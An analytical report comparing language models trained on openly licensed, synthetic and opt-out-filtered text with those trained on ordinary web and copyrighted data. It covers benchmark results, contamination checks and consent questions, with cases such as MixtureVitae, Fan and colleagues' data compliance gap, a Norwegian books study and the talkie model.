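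The two results are more similar when scores are measured as points above random guessing. At 28 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb averaged 13.4 points above guessing and the one trained on the Comma mixture averaged 10.2, or 76% as much. At 300 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu was 25.2 points above guessing and the Comma mixture was 18.7 points above, or 74% as much. The experiments used different tests and web corpora, so the close match is partly luck, but the second result doesn't contradict the first.

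The two experiments do conflict on ARC, where the mixture tied with FineWeb in the first but was 12 to 14 points behind FineWeb-Edu in the second. The educational filter probably explains most of this. The Common Pile has many papers and textbooks, which help with school science, but FineWeb-Edu consists of the web pages most likely to help with it.

The comparison with the Pile is harder to explain. With models of the same size, the Comma mixture scored about a point higher than the Pile at 28 billion tokens but 4 points lower at 300 billion. Longer training may have favoured the Pile, and the larger set of tests includes some that nobody had used to tune the mixture. The training settings also changed. Neither team ran the experiments needed to separate these possible causes.

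Training for longer also tends to widen the gaps, because models that score barely above chance can't differ much. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the differences between corpora also grew with model size, while the order of the well-known web corpora stayed almost the same. Their published rank correlations imply that, at every model size, the Comma mixture ranked below all six corpora that contain ordinary unlicensed web text. So far, there is no sign that larger models compensate for what open text lacks.

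Extrapolating from small models is still risky. The model trained on MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine at 0.13 billion parameters but fourth at 1.7 billion, so a team that tested only the smallest size would have dismissed the corpus.

### Permission or selection

These experiments don't isolate the effect of permission, because the corpora differ in their sources, filters and proportions of each kind of text as well as in their licences. Among the six corpora built largely from unlicensed web text, average scores range from 54% for the Pile to 64% for Nemotron-CC-HQ. Permission doesn't explain that 10-point spread, which is wider than the gap between FineWeb-Edu and the Comma mixture.

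Part of the open corpora's deficit could therefore come from how their text was selected, which more work might fix. The clearest example is Common Corpus, which Nezhurina and colleagues described in the first version of their paper as a multilingual pool that had not been filtered for training. They were not surprised that it did worse than filtered English corpora. The Common Pile shows what cleaning and weighting can achieve, since its mixture clearly beat the other open corpora.

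But strict filtering requires a large supply of text. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Equally strict filtering would cut the Common Pile's 460 billion cleaned tokens to about 40 billion. A permission rule can thus lower quality indirectly, by shrinking the supply so much that developers have to keep mediocre text.

A Norwegian experiment comes closer to isolating the contribution of copyrighted work. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) measured how adding material controlled by publishers to the training data affected Norwegian models. Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. The value of copyrighted text appears to depend on the kind of text and on what the tests measure, so someone who wanted a model to write novels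 might judge the fiction differently.

### What the tests leave out

Neither of the two main experiments tested programming, even though code files make up 13% of the Comma mixture. Nguyen and colleagues did, using models trained with the open-sci-ref recipe on 300 billion tokens. They evaluated the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and on HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short Python programming tasks.

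| Corpus | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 32% | 38% |
| Comma mixture | 6% | 13% | 22% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| SlimPajama | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| DCLM | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The model trained on the Comma mixture was much better at programming than those trained on the web corpora, which contain little code. But developers who train on web text normally add code from a separate collection, and one of the best known, The Stack, was itself assembled from permissively licensed code. The table is therefore better evidence that requiring permission does little harm to programming ability than that open text is superior.

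Other omissions probably make open text look better than it is. All the tests in the two main experiments are in English, and nearly all have the model choose between short answers. They don't test whether it can write a story, follow a long document or discuss recent events. The Common Pile has little recent news or modern fiction, so a model trained on it might do worse at these tasks than its average scores suggest. Neither team put its models through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training might narrow the performance gap by teaching missing skills, but it might not supply missing knowledge.

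Finally, the models are very small by current standards. The larger of the two experiments used 300 billion training tokens, and Qwen3's developers used 120 times as many. A developer can train on 300 billion tokens without repeating the whole of the cleaned Common Pile, so the experiments mostly measure the quality of open text and barely test the effect of its scarcity, which could matter more for a frontier model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger controlled comparison of open and unlicensed corpora. Nezhurina and colleagues list longer runs on the permissively licensed corpora as future work.

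## Synthetic text as a way to close the gap

Open corpora contain plenty of patents and court opinions but few of the questions, dialogues and worked solutions that teach a model to sit exams or solve problems. People rarely publish that kind of text under an open licence. Developers can instead have an existing model write it, producing what is called synthetic text.

The process usually starts from a seed, such as an encyclopedia article or a maths problem. A program passes the seed to a language model, the generator, and prompts it to write, say, ten questions about the article and explain each answer. The developer then throws out repetitive or faulty output and trains a new model on the rest. If the article has an open licence and the generator's licence puts no conditions on its output, the new text looks openly licensed too.

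Some synthetic text doesn't need a generator model. For MixtureVitae, the corpus that came within a point of FineWeb-Edu in the larger experiment, Nguyen and colleagues wrote scripts that fill problem templates with names and numbers and print the solution step by step. One problem is to work out how many pencils Sarah and Asaf have between them, given some facts about their ages.

### What is in MixtureVitae

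The first version of the MixtureVitae paper put the corpus at 211 billion tokens, and a later version put it at 422 billion. The figure for The Stack, the corpus's main source of human-written code, also doubled, from 26.6 billion to 53.2 billion, so the team probably changed how it counted tokens rather than adding text.

Ordinary web pages make up only about 8% of the corpus. The team found them by searching three existing web corpora. It took pages from government sites and from about 50 sites whose terms two of the authors had read, then added pages containing a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and dropped those containing "all rights reserved". This is looser than the Common Pile's procedure, in which people checked that a licence covered a whole site. The list of sites includes Fandom, a fan-wiki host where licence laundering is a known risk.

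Nguyen and colleagues sort everything into three tiers by legal risk:

- Tier 1, about 75% of the corpus, is public-domain and openly licensed work, plus synthetic text whose seeds and generator both have permissive licences.
- Tier 2 is material with a permissive label that nobody has fully audited, such as The Stack. A subdivision, 2(b), holds text from generators with restrictive licences, such as Meta's Llama, and text with seeds of doubtful origin, such as reviews from Amazon and IMDb.
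- Tier 3 is text from government and other civic websites.

Many pages from other governments are under copyright. The MixtureVitae team relies on fair use and the EU's text and data mining exception for these pages, and notes that Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt when it collected them. Some of the dataset therefore meets only an opt-out standard.

The sources the team lists as wholly or partly synthetic total about 210 billion tokens, half of the corpus. They were made in different ways, as these examples show.

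| Source | Tokens (billions) | Seeds | Written by | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlaiveAI Reasoning | 38.4 | None listed | Permissively licensed model | 1 |
| Nemotron science and maths | 22.3 | Stack Overflow posts and chatbot conversations | Permissively licensed model | 1 |
| OpenThoughts | 18.8 | Public sets of maths and coding problems | Permissively licensed model | 1 |
| EuroPat | 11.6 | Patents, turned into image captions | Permissively licensed model | 1 |
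| DeepMind Math | 4.2 | None | Script | 1 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 3.2 | Two sets of maths problems | Llama | 2(b) |

### Where the near-parity with FineWeb-Edu comes from

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) report in *open-sci-ref-0.02* that almost all of MixtureVitae's catching up came from its scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests, it trailed by five points on average and led only on BoolQ.

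FineWeb-Edu's model was close to guessing on both, and a shortage of text doesn't fully explain why. Training on a trillion tokens instead of 300 billion raised its scores only to 32% and 23%. MixtureVitae's model had much more practice with the multiple-choice format. Its corpus includes 10 billion tokens from P3, a collection that turns academic datasets, including ARC, PIQA and BoolQ, into prompts, and the team recast P3 in multiple-choice form. Its score of 39% on MMLU still reflects some knowledge, because practice with the format can't supply the answers. But FineWeb-Edu's model may have learned about as much and score lower because it can't handle the format.

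In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues say that MixtureVitae "catches up" with FineWeb-Edu. Their average left out CommonsenseQA, MixtureVitae's best result relative to FineWeb-Edu, so the choice of tests can't explain why the later comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues is less favourable, but the scoring method might. A model's answer to these questions is the option whose words it assigns the highest probability, which favours short options. Nezhurina and colleagues corrected for length on HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, and MixtureVitae trails on all of them. Nguyen and colleagues list plain accuracy for every test. Neither team says how much the difference in scoring affects the results.

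### Maths, code and the check for leaked answers

The gains in maths and programming are much larger and harder to dispute. MixtureVitae's model scored far higher than those trained on the other corpora. It also beat SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, Hugging Face's finished assistant of the same size, on GSM8K (53% to 37%), HumanEval (32% to 28%) and MBPP (38% to 37%). SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, more than 36 times as many as MixtureVitae's model.

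Nguyen and colleagues trained three models, each on about 100 billion tokens, to find out which part of the corpus was responsible. IF-Eval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training text | GSM8K | MBPP | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 47% | 34% | 14% |
| Without web text | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| Without instruction, reasoning and maths text | 3% | 14% | 19% |

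Removing the instruction and reasoning text eliminated nearly all of the model's maths ability, while removing the web text did little harm. The instruction and reasoning text did not improve results on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. In the full-length runs, too, MixtureVitae's model scored 19% on that test, level with the model trained on the Comma mixture. Worked solutions seem to have improved the model's problem solving but not its ability to follow instructions.

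Synthetic text carries a particular risk of leaking test questions, because a generator trained on them can reproduce them in the new corpus. Nguyen and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words, ignoring very common ones, that also appeared in a test but not in that test's own training questions. They flagged a document if it had at least three such matches and these made up at least 0.1% of its runs. Across 346 million documents, they found almost no overlap with ARC, HellaSwag or PIQA, a modest amount with MMLU and BoolQ, and somewhat more with the programming tests.

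They then trained a new model without any of the flagged documents, and it did slightly better than the original. That is good evidence that copied test questions didn't inflate the scores. But exact matching misses paraphrases, which generators are especially good at producing. The team avoided looser methods because those also flag harmless text, such as common facts and standard algorithms. The scan also didn't cover CommonsenseQA, where MixtureVitae's lead over FineWeb-Edu was largest.

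### Training almost entirely on synthetic text

About half of MixtureVitae's tokens still come from text written by people. Pleias' *SYNTH* is a synthetic corpus meant to train small reasoning models from start to finish. Pleias made it by expanding 58,698 Wikipedia articles into 79.6 million texts totaling about 75 billion tokens, an average of about 1,350 texts and 1.3 million tokens per article.

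The larger of the two models trained on it, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters and came out in November 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Both models used fewer than 200 billion tokens, and Pleias says that models with equal or worse performance used 10 to 50 times as much data. Pleias ranks Baguettotron best in its class on MMLU, GSM8K and HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. The other model, Monad, has only 56 million parameters but scores above chance on the same tests. Pleias also noticed that MMLU scores began to rise very early in training, which fits the idea that training on questions and answers helps a model handle that format.

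SYNTH makes a shortage of open text look much less serious, at least for small models. English Wikipedia alone has more than a hundred times as many articles as Pleias used. Nguyen and colleagues likewise propose to reach trillions of tokens by generating more text, rephrasing web pages and translating what they have, though they haven't tried it at that scale. But a Wikipedia article has a few thousand tokens, so most of the 1.3 million tokens generated from it must be rewording or material the generator added.

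### Whether permission carries through a generator

Whatever a generator adds to synthetic text comes from its own training data. For example, a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated some of the exercises in MixtureVitae. Nezhurina and colleagues list Qwen2.5 as trained on 18 trillion tokens, nine times the size of Common Corpus, so much of that text almost certainly had no open licence. The coding model's permissive licence lets anyone use it, but Alibaba could not give permission on behalf of the people whose writing it was trained on.

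On one view, synthetic text only moves the consent problem to the model that generates it. A permissive licence on the generator doesn't cover the text it was trained on, just as FineWeb's licence doesn't cover the web pages it contains. A novelist who objects to AI training has little reason to feel better if a second model learns from one trained on her book instead of from the book itself. The generator may also repeat passages it has memorised, which would put her sentences in a corpus labelled as open.

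The counterargument is that nobody owns facts or skills. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the method for solving a problem about ages and pencils. A teacher who learned algebra from copyrighted textbooks can write new exercises without the publishers' permission, and her pupils don't need it to learn from them. Even if training the generator was wrong, a developer who uses only its original output doesn't copy anyone's book again.

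I find the second argument fairly convincing on lawfulness, provided that the developer screens out memorised passages. It is much weaker on consent. If someone refused to let her work help build AI systems, her work has still helped build the second system, because the text that trained it would not exist in its present form without her work and that of millions of others.

How much this matters depends on how much of the text comes from the seed. A caption that restates a patent gets most of its content from the patent. A method called Magpie is at the other extreme. It gives the generator only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the generator writes both the question and the answer, so all the content comes from the generator's training. MixtureVitae includes some Magpie text, and its largest synthetic source, GlaiveAI Reasoning, has no listed seeds.

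The tiers don't capture this difference. Text from Llama goes into 2(b) because Meta's licence restricts what people may do with the model, while text from a generator with an Apache licence can go into Tier 1 whatever the generator was trained on. The tiers are thus based on the permission of the company that made the generator, regardless of whether the writers of its training data gave theirs. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Meta's terms bind them, since their own supplier never passed those terms on, but they concede that this is open to debate. They also found that a model trained without the 2(b) text performed practically as well. A developer can therefore avoid restrictive generator licences with almost no loss of performance, but the experiment doesn't show how much performance would be lost by avoiding generators trained on unlicensed text.

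Kandpal and colleagues left AI-written text out of the Common Pile. This avoids the question of whether such text is acceptable, but it also excludes the kind of material that helped MixtureVitae most. They still used Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser trained on audio collected online, to transcribe videos. Few people would object to this, because the words in a transcript are the speaker's, and the speaker's channel had chosen an open licence.

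### A chain with consent at every step

A synthetic corpus is free of unlicensed data only if all the text used to produce it was permitted. This includes the seeds, the generator's pretraining text, and the examples used to train it to follow instructions, which developers often take from other companies' chatbots. It also includes the training data of any model that filters or grades the output. For the corpus to count as consented rather than just openly licensed, everyone who wrote text used at any of these stages must also have agreed to AI training.

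*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could make such a chain possible, although it was designed to get more out of existing data. First, a program finds pairs of related documents within a corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. A model then learns to write the second document in a pair from the first. Finally, the model writes new documents from the whole corpus, and the developers train on the original and new documents together. The model needs no text from outside the corpus, so if the corpus were openly licensed, the whole chain would be too.

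As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general-purpose corpus made this way from permitted text alone. The closest example is text produced by scripts rather than a generator model. It makes up about 4.7 billion tokens of MixtureVitae, or 1% of the corpus, and is all maths.

The generator probably doesn't need to be large, since models with more than about 1 billion parameters seem to bring no further benefit, at least for rephrasing web pages. The harder problem is that a generator trained on open text lacks the skills it is supposed to teach. In maths and programming, a developer could have the model attempt each problem many times and keep only the solutions that a program can verify. The small Comma-mixture model's 6% success rate on GSM8K means about 17 attempts for each correct answer, and some of those answers would come from faulty reasoning. Programs can't verify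 casual conversation this way, and a generator trained on hardly any recent news can't write about it.

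## Experiments that remove the data of those who object

Most web text has no open licence, but most of its owners haven't objected to AI training either. A developer can therefore use the ordinary web and leave out only the sites that object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what they call the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between a model trained on a corpus and one trained on the same corpus without the pages of sites that opt out of AI crawling. The gap varies with the tests, the size of the model and the length of training.

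### Two ways to measure the gap

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file when it visits, but many sites added blocks later. The team therefore applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to the whole corpus, including pages collected years earlier. They removed pages closed to AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which cut the corpus's tokens by 8%. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss language model, used the same kind of retroactive filter and lost more English text than text in other languages.

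Even the unfiltered corpus lacks pages that already blocked Common Crawl's crawler when it visited. The experiment therefore measures the performance lost by honouring later objections, which is probably less than the loss from honouring all of them.

The direct way to measure the gap is to train one model on each version of the corpus. Fan and colleagues did this with 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The filtered corpus had far more tokens than that, so other pages took the place of the missing ones. The comparison therefore shows what a model loses without those particular pages, but it doesn't measure the effect of having less text overall.

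The less compute-intensive way is to train a single model on filtered text and vary only the final phase of training, when the training program makes progressively smaller adjustments to the weights. Some copies of the model finish on filtered text, and others get some of the removed pages back. This only approximates the gap, but it resembles the situation of a developer who obtains a publisher's archive late in a project.

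### General knowledge and news

The table gives the results, in percent, for the models trained from scratch. For the last column, the team also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which cut about another 4% of tokens.

| Test | Guessing | Unfiltered | Opted-out sites removed | All listed news sites removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
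| ARC-Easy | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Published average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without Winogrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

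On the published averages, the filtered model is slightly better than the unfiltered one. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, on which the unfiltered model was close to guessing. Without Winogrande, the filtered model trails by 0.3 points. The team trained each model only once, so a difference this small in either direction means little. (The scores in the last column actually average 42.75, slightly above the published figure.)

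Removing the news sites made no visible difference. The team also tested on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions, and found no drop in performance on political claims or on facts that had changed over time, the areas where news should help most.

The filtered model did noticeably worse on two other parts of Pinocchio. One tests facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other uses claims that people have altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that the first result arose because maths, science and medical sites contain many tables, and the second because newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Removing news had little effect elsewhere, which counts against the second explanation.

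### Medical pages

For the method that needed less compute, the team picked three groups from the 50 domains that had lost the most pages. The news sites, such as the BBC and *The New York Times*, had about 1 billion tokens, and the maths and science sites had 1.4 billion. The medical sites, such as WebMD and BioMed Central, had about 10 billion. The team added one group at a time to the last 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run, and to the last 100 billion of a 1.7-trillion-token run.

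Only the medical pages had a consistent effect in the longer run. PubMedQA contains yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research, and the health and science part of Pinocchio contains questions about whether claims are true.

| Test | Training tokens | Filtered only | With news | With medicine | With maths and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 100 billion | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
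| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 100 billion | 41.5% | 41.3% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 1.7 trillion | 44.5% | 44.7% | 46.9% | 45.6% |

The evidence for a medical gap is suggestive at best. PubMedQA has only 1,000 expert-labelled questions, so the 1.6-point gain amounts to at most 16 of them. The gain is absent from the shorter run, perhaps because those models had learned too little for it to appear on a test where always answering "yes" would score about 55%.

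The amounts of text were also tiny. Fan and colleagues added the pages in their natural proportion to a filtered corpus that they put at 4.5 trillion tokens, which is larger than the standard release of FineWeb-Edu. Medical pages therefore made up about 0.2% of the last stretch of training, and news pages about 0.02%. So little news was unlikely to change anything, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence that news is worthless. Removing all 1,158 publishers is a better test.

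Some of the missing medical text is also available with permission. BioMed Central blocks crawlers but publishes most of its papers under CC BY, and developers can get many of them from PubMed Central instead. Stack Exchange is also on the team's list of blocked domains, but its users' posts are openly licensed and appear in the Common Pile.

### Refused text that stays in the corpus

The gap is small partly because few sites opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit that found restrictive robots.txt rules on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains, and sometimes a platform's settings, rather than the site's owner, determine the rules. The gap is also small because blocked text is often still available elsewhere.

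Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the corpus for runs of 50 words that also appeared on three blocked sites. Filtering reduced the share of documents with a match to *The New York Times* from 0.354% to 0.267%, leaving about three-quarters of the overlap. Many of these matches were copies of the newspaper's articles. One was a report on a Google quantum computing laboratory, republished in full on a personal blog that doesn't block crawlers.

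Some matches are text that the blocked site doesn't own. Medical Xpress, for instance, republishes university press releases and agency stories that other sites also carry. One match with Stack Exchange was a passage from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is in the public domain. The overlap therefore overstates how much of the blocked sites' own material remains in the training data.

The team also tested what the models had learned from 12,800 *Times* articles. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The longest matching string averaged 23.1 for the unfiltered model and 21.3 for the filtered one. The filtered model had seen few of the articles but matched them almost as well, presumably because much of the overlap consists of common phrases.

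The unfiltered model answered 28.9% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in the articles correctly, and the filtered model 27.5%, with 25% expected from guessing. Fan and colleagues interpret the gap as a loss of specific knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions could easily be due to chance. A filtered model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, higher than the unfiltered model trained on 100 billion, so longer training on other pages helped at least as much as including the newspaper's pages.

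This makes refusal much less effective for a publisher than it sounds. Robots.txt only controls access to a web address, so the filter can miss copies of the publisher's articles at other addresses. Even a filter that removed every copy wouldn't stop a model from learning what the publisher's reporters discovered, because copyright doesn't prevent other outlets from retelling the facts in their own words.

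The near-zero gap therefore reflects only the effect of obeying robots.txt, and fully honouring the refusals behind it might reduce performance more. A stricter developer could also find and delete copies of blocked articles, but Fan and colleagues didn't test this. They argue that filtering individual documents is difficult because it is often unclear who owns a page's text, as with Medical Xpress.

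### Facts with few other sources

When a page is removed from the training data, a model can still learn its facts from copies and retellings, if there are any. A major news event appears on thousands of sites, whereas an obscure fact may be on one or two. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of a set of short factual questions, many about niche subjects, dropped every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had restricted AI use. This cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855, which gives an idea of how often the few sources for such facts are closed to AI.

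Some of those answers are surely available elsewhere, so a model trained without those publishers wouldn't necessarily miss all 30%. But the revised test can't measure the loss, because the developers removed the questions most likely to show it. General tests such as MMLU have a similar limitation, since most of their questions are about things that many sources cover.

Removing this data could also harm larger models more. Fan and colleagues point out that models of about a billion parameters memorise little and can't do much of the reasoning that maths and science require. A larger model can retain more rare facts, so removing the only source of those facts might matter more. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

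The filter now removes more. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. This isn't directly comparable with the 8% figure, because the sample covered only the million most popular domains. The study found no decline in educational quality, as the share of FineWeb's text that was good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

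### Books and newspapers in Norway

The Norwegian study directly tested how much books improve a model, which Fan's experiment couldn't do because web pages rarely contain whole books. In late 2023, rights holders had asked the government for compensation if developers used their work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence. With the rights holders' consent, de la Rosa and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from the web, public-domain works and other sources. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including 26 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control.

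They scored the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summarisation and answering questions. To see which material helped, they also trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on various parts of the publishers' text. These are some of the average changes relative to the base model.

| Added text | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Full extended corpus, trained from scratch | +6.7% |
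| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction books | −1.4% |

The base model didn't get the extra steps, so some of the gains in the lower rows may come from longer training. The extended corpus also had more foreign-language text, which the team added to keep the languages in proportion. Even so, newspapers seem much more valuable here than in Fan's experiment. Norwegian has far less text from other sources, so a model has fewer places to learn the same facts and style. Fiction lowered the average but made the models' writing more varied.

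The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from random weights. De la Rosa and colleagues say the extra training on other text may have made the Norwegian material less important, or Mistral may already have learned from similar copyrighted works. They couldn't tell which was right because Mistral's training data is not public. A small amount of training in following instructions, on nearly 5,000 examples, also narrowed the gap between the base and extended models.

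After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on newspapers that the team had thought it could share. The team removed a few newspapers, about 1 billion words in total, and trained new models. As in Fan's experiment, the new models performed about as well as the originals, although leaving out all the publishers' material clearly reduced performance.

### What pirated books add

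Some evidence about English books comes from a lawsuit in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their work. Judge Vince Chhabria explains in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that books are especially valuable because they are well written and stay coherent over great length, which teaches a model to handle long passages. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The judge also saw plenty of evidence that books make models more creative and better at writing long texts, abilities that multiple-choice tests don't measure.

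In Meta's own experiments, researchers replaced some of a model's training data with books from LibGen, a pirate library, according to dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training*. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved the BoolQ score by 4.5%, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. Gains on SocialIQA reached 5.5%. The result for fiction is the opposite of the Norwegian one, but a weak model can gain on BoolQ just by answering "yes" more often.

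In a court filing, *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta called the contribution of any one book "infinitesimally small and negligible" and concluded that no market for licensing such books is likely to form. This is compatible with the employees' enthusiasm, because a large library can be valuable even if no single book is. But the argument weakens any claim that Meta needed a particular author's book. If one book adds so little, Meta could leave it out when its author objects and lose almost nothing, apart from the work of finding it. The loss would become serious only if many authors refused.

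In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) looked for traces of the pirated book collection Books3 in finished models. They hid a character's name in a short passage from each of 12,916 books and asked models to supply it. Famous books are more likely to be in Books3 and also more likely to have their characters discussed online, so simply comparing books inside and outside the collection would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on Books3 covering some publication years better than others, which should affect a book's chance of inclusion but not its fame.

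Models did better on books in the collection, and the difference was larger for less popular titles. This fits the pattern for obscure facts. A model can learn about a bestseller from reviews and summaries, but there may be no substitute for the text of a little-read novel. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, puts the relative gains at 21 to 23% for GPT models and 7 to 9% for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model, with no detectable effect for a small Llama model.

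Sag objects to calling this "performance". Earlier researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation, and a model that recalls a character's name isn't necessarily better at summarising, reasoning or following instructions. He is right that the measure is limited. Although the study is good evidence that access to a book gives a model knowledge of that book, it is poor evidence that the model becomes more capable in general.

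*Stacked from One* (2026) measures something a little closer to general ability. It extended the amount of text that Llama 2 could process at once and found that training without Books3 made the model worse at predicting text. The paper suggests that the reason is the books' expert, well-organised writing. Better prediction usually helps a model, but it is only an indirect measure of how well the model does the tasks people use it for.

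### Why an open-licence rule costs more

Fan's near-zero gap is consistent with the large gap for openly licensed corpora, because an opt-out rule keeps pages whose owners have said nothing about their use, while an open-licence rule removes them. The opt-out rule kept 92% of the tokens, whereas an open-licence rule would discard nearly all of them. Kandpal and colleagues' search for Creative Commons pages left about 15 billion tokens after cleaning, roughly a thousandth of the 15 trillion in FineWeb. Their search missed many open pages, but even ten times as many tokens would be only 1% of FineWeb.

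The rules also leave different kinds of writing in the training data. Fan's filter reduced the share of news and of science and technology pages and raised the share of personal blogs, which the Common Pile largely lacks. The effect appears on HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, where removing objectors' data left the score unchanged at 42.0%, whereas the Comma mixture of open text trailed FineWeb by 8 points in the smaller controlled comparison.

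Fan and colleagues blur this distinction when they conclude that developers can train equally good general-purpose models on "fully open data". Their filtered corpus is open only in the sense that its sites hadn't blocked crawlers by January 2025.

Little is known about how rules between these extremes would affect model performance. The Norwegian publishers' text made up about a third of the extended corpus, and models trained without it did measurably worse. If objections grow from covering 8% of web text to covering a third, the 2025 English results may no longer be a good guide, particularly if the sites that still allow crawling have few copies of the withdrawn text.

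## Released language models and their distance from the frontier

The largest controlled comparison of open text with ordinary web text used models of 1.7 billion parameters, which are too small for most practical work. Several teams have since released larger models trained under a permission rule. These models give a better idea of what is possible under such a rule, but comparisons between them aren't controlled, so they are weaker evidence of how much the rule reduces capability. The table lists the main models, starting with those trained under the strictest rule.

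| Model | Released | Text allowed in pretraining | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | April 2026 | Text from before 1931 | 13 billion | 0.26 trillion |
| Comma v0.1 | June 2025 | Public domain and open licences | 7 billion | 1 or 2 trillion |
| Apertus 1.0 | September 2025 | Public datasets, minus sites that opted out | 8 or 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | The same | 8 or 70 billion | About 19 trillion (8B) or 17 trillion (70B), including images and sound |

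### A model that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The training data ends with 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. In much of the world, copyright depends instead on when the author died, so a novel published in 1930 by someone who died in 1970 is still under copyright in the European Union.

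Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, says the base model's training data is entirely out of copyright. This is a slight overstatement even under US copyright law. The model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so later text must have got past the filter. Levine and his co-authors say this can happen when, for example, old books contain modern introductions and footnotes.

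Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. It is available for download on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did clearly worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Scanning errors probably explain part of the rest of talkie's deficit. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventionally scanned old text as from human transcriptions of the same works. Simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. Much of the deficit therefore comes from the age and condition of talkie's training text, which wouldn't affect a model trained on recent openly licensed writing.

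Models trained only on pre-1931 text can write a little Python if the prompt includes examples. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example, such as changing a plus to a minus to turn an encoding function into a decoding one.

The chat version of talkie doesn't meet the same standard as the base model. The team trained it to answer questions partly on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but also used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. The team estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which it thought would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

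### Comma and the models of 2023

Two of the open corpora, KL3M and Common Corpus, have their own models, but these are small. The largest model in PleIAs's Pleias 1.0 series, which was trained on Common Corpus, has 3 billion parameters. The KL3M models, which the non-profit Fairly Trained certified, are about the same size or smaller. In the smaller controlled comparison, both corpora produced weaker models than the Comma mixture, so Comma is better evidence of how well models trained on open text can perform.

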